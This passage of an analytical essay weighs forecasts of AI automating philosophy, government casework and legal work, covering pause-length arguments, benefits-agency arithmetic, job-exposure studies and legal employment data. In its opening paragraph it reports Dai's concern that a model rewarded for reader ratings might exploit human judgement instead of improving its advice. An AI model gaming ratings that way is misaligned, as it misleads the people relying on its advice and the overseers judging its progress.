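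Dai's main objection is that extra effort could backfire. People can currently assess progress in philosophy only by their own judgement, and exploiting that judgement may be easier for a model than making real progress. The experiment with The Ethicist illustrates the danger. Developers who rewarded a model for high ratings from readers would get higher ratings, but might have no way to tell whether the advice had improved.

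Dai also disputes MacAskill's view that the first months matter most. If a good future requires people to solve several problems, solving most of them may not be enough. Dai illustrates this with a formula in which the chance of solving one problem is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). If *x* is the length of a pause in years and there are four independent problems, the chances are:

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
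| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

For one problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first. For all four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first and about 28 times as much as going from six months to a year.

This depends heavily on how quickly people make progress. In Dai's formula, the chance of failing on each problem halves every ten years. If AI help made it halve every year, extending the time from six months to a year would raise the chance of solving all four problems by about 14 percentage points, and the second decade would add almost nothing. MacAskill's position is therefore much stronger if AI can greatly speed up philosophy, but Dai doubts anyone could confirm that it can.

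Dai concedes that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because they don't require waiting for experimental results. But the lack of experiments also makes philosophy hard to trust. Dai has also come to think that good strategic advice might matter even more than good philosophy if nobody can arrange a pause, since people are so bad at strategy.

### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

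In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it is often sensible for governments to postpone the hardest questions until AI can answer them well, but that some decisions will come before then. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people and institutions still think and negotiate at roughly their present speed.

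Some problems may arise before AI is good enough to help with them. A political leader could use moderately capable AI to seize power, for instance. More capable AI might later be able to work out how to restore the balance of power, but the leader would control it.

Other choices are easier to make early because they set precedents. Countries are now negotiating norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. New treaties and institutions also take years to set up, and officials need time to learn about a subject before they can use advice on it.

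An agreement may also be possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They could then agree in advance that whichever country builds superintelligence first must share the gains. A country that had already won would have no reason to sign and little reason to keep an earlier promise, so the argument works only if the two countries can find a way to bind the winner.

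Deciding early means relying on whatever advice is available at the time, and a bad precedent can last as long as a good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to prepare. Governments could remove procurement rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment. Developers could decide now whether their models should challenge users' views or flatter them. People could also gather the data and write the well-defined questions that would let AI help sooner.

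They also propose decisions that would leave the main question open. For example, countries could agree that for now nobody may send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval. The negotiators would only need to know that the probes would be very hard to call back, not how humanity should govern the galaxy.

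## How much of the work is covered, and how forecasts have fared

A lot of government work is routine. Whether machines could do "most" government work depends partly on whether it is measured by the number of cases or by the hours spent on them.

### Cases and hours

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. Routine claims make up 85% and take an officer ten minutes each, while the other 15% are hard and take three hours each. The routine claims take about 14,200 hours in total and the hard ones take 45,000. If the agency automates every routine claim, it can truthfully say that software decides 85% of its cases, but it saves only 24% of its officers' hours.

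This assumes that the software can tell the two kinds apart. Suppose instead that one hard claim in ten looks routine on paper, and the software decides all 1,500 of these wrongly. At first the agency seems to save even more, because its officers no longer spend three hours on each of them. But if claimants appeal and each mistake takes 12 hours to put right, nearly all of the saving disappears:

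| | Claims the software decides | Officers' hours | Hours saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No automation | 0 | 59,167 | 0% |
| Software decides the routine claims and makes no mistakes | 85,000 | 45,000 | 24% |
| 1,500 hard claims slip through and nobody corrects them | 86,500 | 40,500 | 32% |
| 1,500 slip through and the agency later corrects them all | 86,500 | 58,500 | 1% |
| Officers check each apparently routine claim for two minutes and catch all 1,500 | 85,000 | 47,883 | 19% |

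Software that gets fewer than 2% of its decisions wrong can therefore save the agency almost nothing. The agency's accounts show the largest savings when nobody corrects the mistakes, which is likely if claimants don't know they can appeal.

With these figures, sending a routine claim to an officer wastes ten minutes, while missing a hard one wastes nine hours (the 12 hours of repair minus the three hours the claim needed anyway). The software should therefore pass a claim to an officer whenever the chance that it is hard exceeds about 1 in 55. If many routine claims look slightly unusual, the share of cases the software decides could fall well below 85%.

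### Two estimates of what software could do

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the UK central government's work AI could automate. The team, based mainly at the Alan Turing Institute, found 377 online services that handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, which don't require an official's judgement, so the team focused on 201 services that require a decision, such as issuing a passport. These handle about 143 million transactions a year.

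Researchers read each service's web page, inferred what officials must do to provide the service, and matched those activities to a standard list of 193 tasks. They classed a task as routine if it was repetitive and followed rules that a programmer could write down. They counted a service as highly automatable if at least three quarters of its tasks were routine. Such services handle 84% of the 143 million transactions.

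This is encouraging for narrow systems, because routine work in this sense is what a rules engine does. However, Straub and colleagues counted tasks without considering how long each takes. A service with three filing tasks and one difficult judgement about an applicant's honesty would qualify, even if the judgement took nearly all the time. They also worked without the agencies' help and could not measure how much of the routine work software already does. They do not think AI could directly replace the staff.

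They calculate that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 2 million hours a year, equal to about 1,200 full-time jobs. That is about a quarter of 1% of a civil service of roughly 500,000 people. The true saving could be many times larger, but working it out from the 84% would require knowing how long each transaction takes.

The study also counts only the transactions that start a service. It includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the work on almost 1.4 million existing ones. Services come and go quickly, as they did during the pandemic and after Britain left the EU, so Straub and colleagues recommend automating general procedures instead of particular services. After a grant scheme closed, an agency could reuse a program that files documents but might have to scrap one built only for that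 scheme.

Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, estimated lawyers' hours directly, using invoices that American law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, sorted into 13 kinds of task. At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review in lawsuits took 4.1% of the hours, legal analysis and strategy 28.5%, court appearances and preparation 13.9%, and legal writing 11.4%.

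Remus and Levy assumed that software would remove 85% of the hours spent on document review. They assumed a 19% cut for tasks with a large structured part, such as research, contract drafting and strategy, and a 5% cut for the rest, including advice, negotiation and court work. Together, these cuts would remove about 13% of lawyers' hours, or about 2.5% a year if firms took five years to adopt the software.

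The assumed 85% cut was deliberately generous, and the other two figures came from studies of a bank and of electronic medical records, so the total is only a rough guide. The invoices also leave out lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession. The breakdown of hours is still useful even if the assumed cuts are wrong, because it shows that document review, where narrow systems have their best record, was a small part of these lawyers' work.

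The 5% figure for legal writing now looks much too low. If general-purpose models halved the time that lawyers spend on both legal writing and strategy, the total saving would rise from 13% to about 27%. Lawyers in the large firms spent about 44% of their hours on court work, advice, negotiation, other communication and investigating facts. Much of that time involves dealing with people, so faster drafting would save little of it.

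### Exposure is not replacement

Many widely quoted figures measure exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could do or help with. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) that AI could automate 44% of the work in US legal occupations. Only office and administrative support had a higher share, at 46%, and the average for all work was about 25%.

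The 44% estimate is based on a US database that describes occupations in terms of 39 kinds of work activity. It counts 13 of these as exposed to generative AI, assumes that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-level difficulty scale, and gives more weight to the important and complex tasks in each job. The estimate therefore depends on a judgement about AI's abilities in March 2023, and no law firm tested it.

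To illustrate the effect on jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half the tasks are exposed, and help workers in jobs where 10% to 49% are. Under this assumption, AI would replace 7% of US workers and help 63%. The average exposure for legal work is just below 50%, but they expected AI to replace workers in some legal jobs.

Even when AI does an exposed task, people may not lose work. Suppose software halves the time a lawyer needs to prepare a will. If the lawyer charges half as much and twice as many people order wills, the lawyer works as long as before. In a lawsuit, each side may spend the time it saves finding new arguments, because the other side is doing the same. Remus and Levy call this a possible arms race. Their estimate assumes the amount of legal work stays constant.

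In 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a ranking of jobs by exposure to AI, which combines three theoretical measures with data on how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. TechInformed explains that the ranking shows where AI can assist with or complete more of a job's tasks, not which jobs will disappear.

### A ranking of legal jobs from 2013

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a program to predict these labels from nine features of each job, such as how much originality, persuasion and manual dexterity it needs, and applied the program to all 702.

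| Occupation | Researchers' own label | Estimated chance of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers | Not automatable | 3.5% |
| Arbitrators and mediators | None | 6% |
| Judges and magistrates | Not automatable | 40% |
| Judges' law clerks | Automatable | 41% |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | None | 64% |
| Interviewers who assess eligibility for government programmes | None | 70% |
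| Paralegals and legal assistants | Automatable | 94% |
| Legal secretaries | None | 98% |

The researchers gave judges and their clerks opposite labels, yet the program gave the two jobs nearly the same score. It also rated hearing officers as about ten times as likely to be automated as arbitrators, although both decide disputes. It may have rated arbitrators and mediators as safer from automation because their work involves more negotiation and persuasion. None of the nine features measures whether the law requires a person to decide or whether the job needs general reasoning.

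The scores also depend on how statisticians group jobs. Connelly's *Solicitors and barristers among professionals least likely to be replaced by robots* describes a British version in which judges, solicitors and barristers shared a score of 3.5%, while paralegals had 66%.

Frey and Osborne said that the jobs at high risk might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", so their forecast can't be fully judged until about 2033. They explicitly did not predict how many jobs would disappear. So far, the forecast's ranking of the support jobs looks more accurate than its numbers. The United States still had 376,200 paralegals in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, and the bureau expects almost the same number in 2034. It says that AI may reduce demand for paralegals by making research and document preparation quicker. The bureau expects the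 number of legal secretaries to fall, according to its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*.

The reasoning behind the ranking has held up less well. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social intelligence would be among the last obstacles for computers, and gave mathematicians a 4.7% chance of automation. AI systems have since achieved gold-medal scores on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though competition problems are not research. Lawyers' low score rested on the same view, so the score is weak evidence that their work is safe. But Frey and Osborne also expected automated legal research to complement lawyers in the medium term, which fits the employment figures so far.

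### Jobs and caseloads by 2026

The US legal services sector employed 1,245,200 people in July 2026, 1.8% more than a year earlier, FindLaw reports. Total US employment fell by 23,000 that month. In May the legal sector had 7.6% more jobs than five years earlier, according to The Law Reporters' *US Legal Sector Employment Hits Record High in May* (2026), although that comparison starts during the recovery from the pandemic.

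These figures rule out a collapse in legal employment, but they don't show that AI has had no effect, since the sector might have grown faster without it. The Law Reporters' *US Legal Sector Leads Nationwide Job Growth as Law Firms Expand* (2026) attributes growth in law firms to mergers, litigation funding and international demand. The total combines lawyers with support staff, and FindLaw points out that it could keep rising even as firms cut traditional support jobs.

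Hiring of new lawyers is a more sensitive measure, because a firm can stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone. Fewer 2025 law graduates found jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers, according to National Association for Law Placement figures cited by FindLaw. AI doing junior lawyers' work could explain the decline, but so could large firms merging or hiring experienced lawyers instead.

People have blamed software too quickly for lawyers' lost work before. A New York Times headline in March 2011 read "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software", but Remus and Levy found that clients had already pushed firms to give document review to cheaper contract lawyers. They also found that 250 large firms had laid off 5,259 lawyers in 2009, after the financial crisis. Software for classifying documents was not widely used until a federal judge approved it in 2012. By then, firms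 with more than 1,000 lawyers were billing only 6% of their time to document review.

Researchers could separate the causes better by comparing firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that waited, and by repeating the study of invoices. If early adopters billed fewer hours for drafting but not for court appearances, AI would be a likely cause. Researchers should also compare prices, since a firm that drafts contracts in half the time may keep the same staff and charge less.

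Some of the clearest changes due to AI have added work. Surden told the April 2026 conference that Saxena covered that American federal courts have recorded at least 1,000 incidents of lawyers filing briefs with made-up citations. In one appeal, a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. The court threw out the result and appointed a new lawyer for the defendant, so others had to redo the work. AI-written bills have also added to the work of Congress's drafting office.

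AI may also increase the number of cases. About three quarters of litigants in American courts have no lawyer, according to panellists at the same conference, and Florida now has a chatbot that guides such people through court filings. Helping someone who would never have hired a lawyer takes no work away from lawyers, and it may give the court another case to handle.

Shlomo Klapper, whose company sells AI to courts, expects litigation to grow as legal help becomes cheaper. He said federal filings had risen 346% since 2004 without any increase in judges. That figure is doubtful, since it would mean each judge receives nearly four and a half times as many cases. Even if it is right, most of that period came before language models were widely used.

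A rise in cases could cancel out the time saved by automation. In the hypothetical agency, officers still have 45,000 hours of work on hard claims after routine claims are perfectly automated. If claims of both kinds then rose by 31% because applying had become easier, officers would work as many hours as they did before automation.

### Forecasts for the next decade

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in American legal occupations to grow about as fast as the average for all occupations between 2025 and 2035, with about 82,600 openings a year. FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026) reports that the bureau forecasts 3.5% growth across all jobs over the decade.

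This is hard to reconcile with the forecast from Harvey's co-founder that AI will match or beat the top experts at any negotiation, litigation or adjudication, if that happens within the decade. Both could be right if demand for legal work rises enough, or if laws continue to require human lawyers and judges. Otherwise, one is probably wrong. In 2013 Frey and Osborne noted that the bureau assumed normal technological progress and no breakthroughs in its projections. To the extent that it still does, the new projection is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI became much better at law.

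Forecasts about AI judges also have to predict what legislatures and courts will allow, which can change even if the software does not. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether a machine will be able to decide a type of case well and whether anyone will authorise it to.

### Which kind of system came first

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo thought it plausible that AI services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built general AI in Ngo's strict sense. Neither has clearly happened, so this expectation is still open. Claude, GPT and Gemini still have uneven abilities, and the best of them recently completed only about a quarter of a set of long legal tasks.

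Ngo's suggestion that a system could imitate lawyers without learning to reason in general ways has held up less well. Developers instead built models that reason about many subjects, then adapted them to law. Even LegalOne started from a general-purpose model.

Ngo's objections to Drexler have fared better. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo expected a merged, fast-learning system to be more efficient than many separate services, and general-purpose models are much like that system. Drexler's idea of giving AI bounded tasks has also survived, but one model can now perform many of the services he expected from separate systems.

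Shah expected services to come first, and they did for some legal work, such as applying citizenship rules and finding relevant emails. But general-purpose models came first, or at least supplied the starting point for the specialised ones, for writing briefs, answering open-ended legal questions and giving reasons for a decision.

This makes the 2019 question harder to answer by experiment. The most direct test would be to train a legal AI on court documents alone and see how much legal work it could do. Few companies have a reason to pay for that now that they can adapt a model that already reads, writes and reasons. If nobody runs the test, it will remain unknown whether such a system was impossible or just a worse investment.
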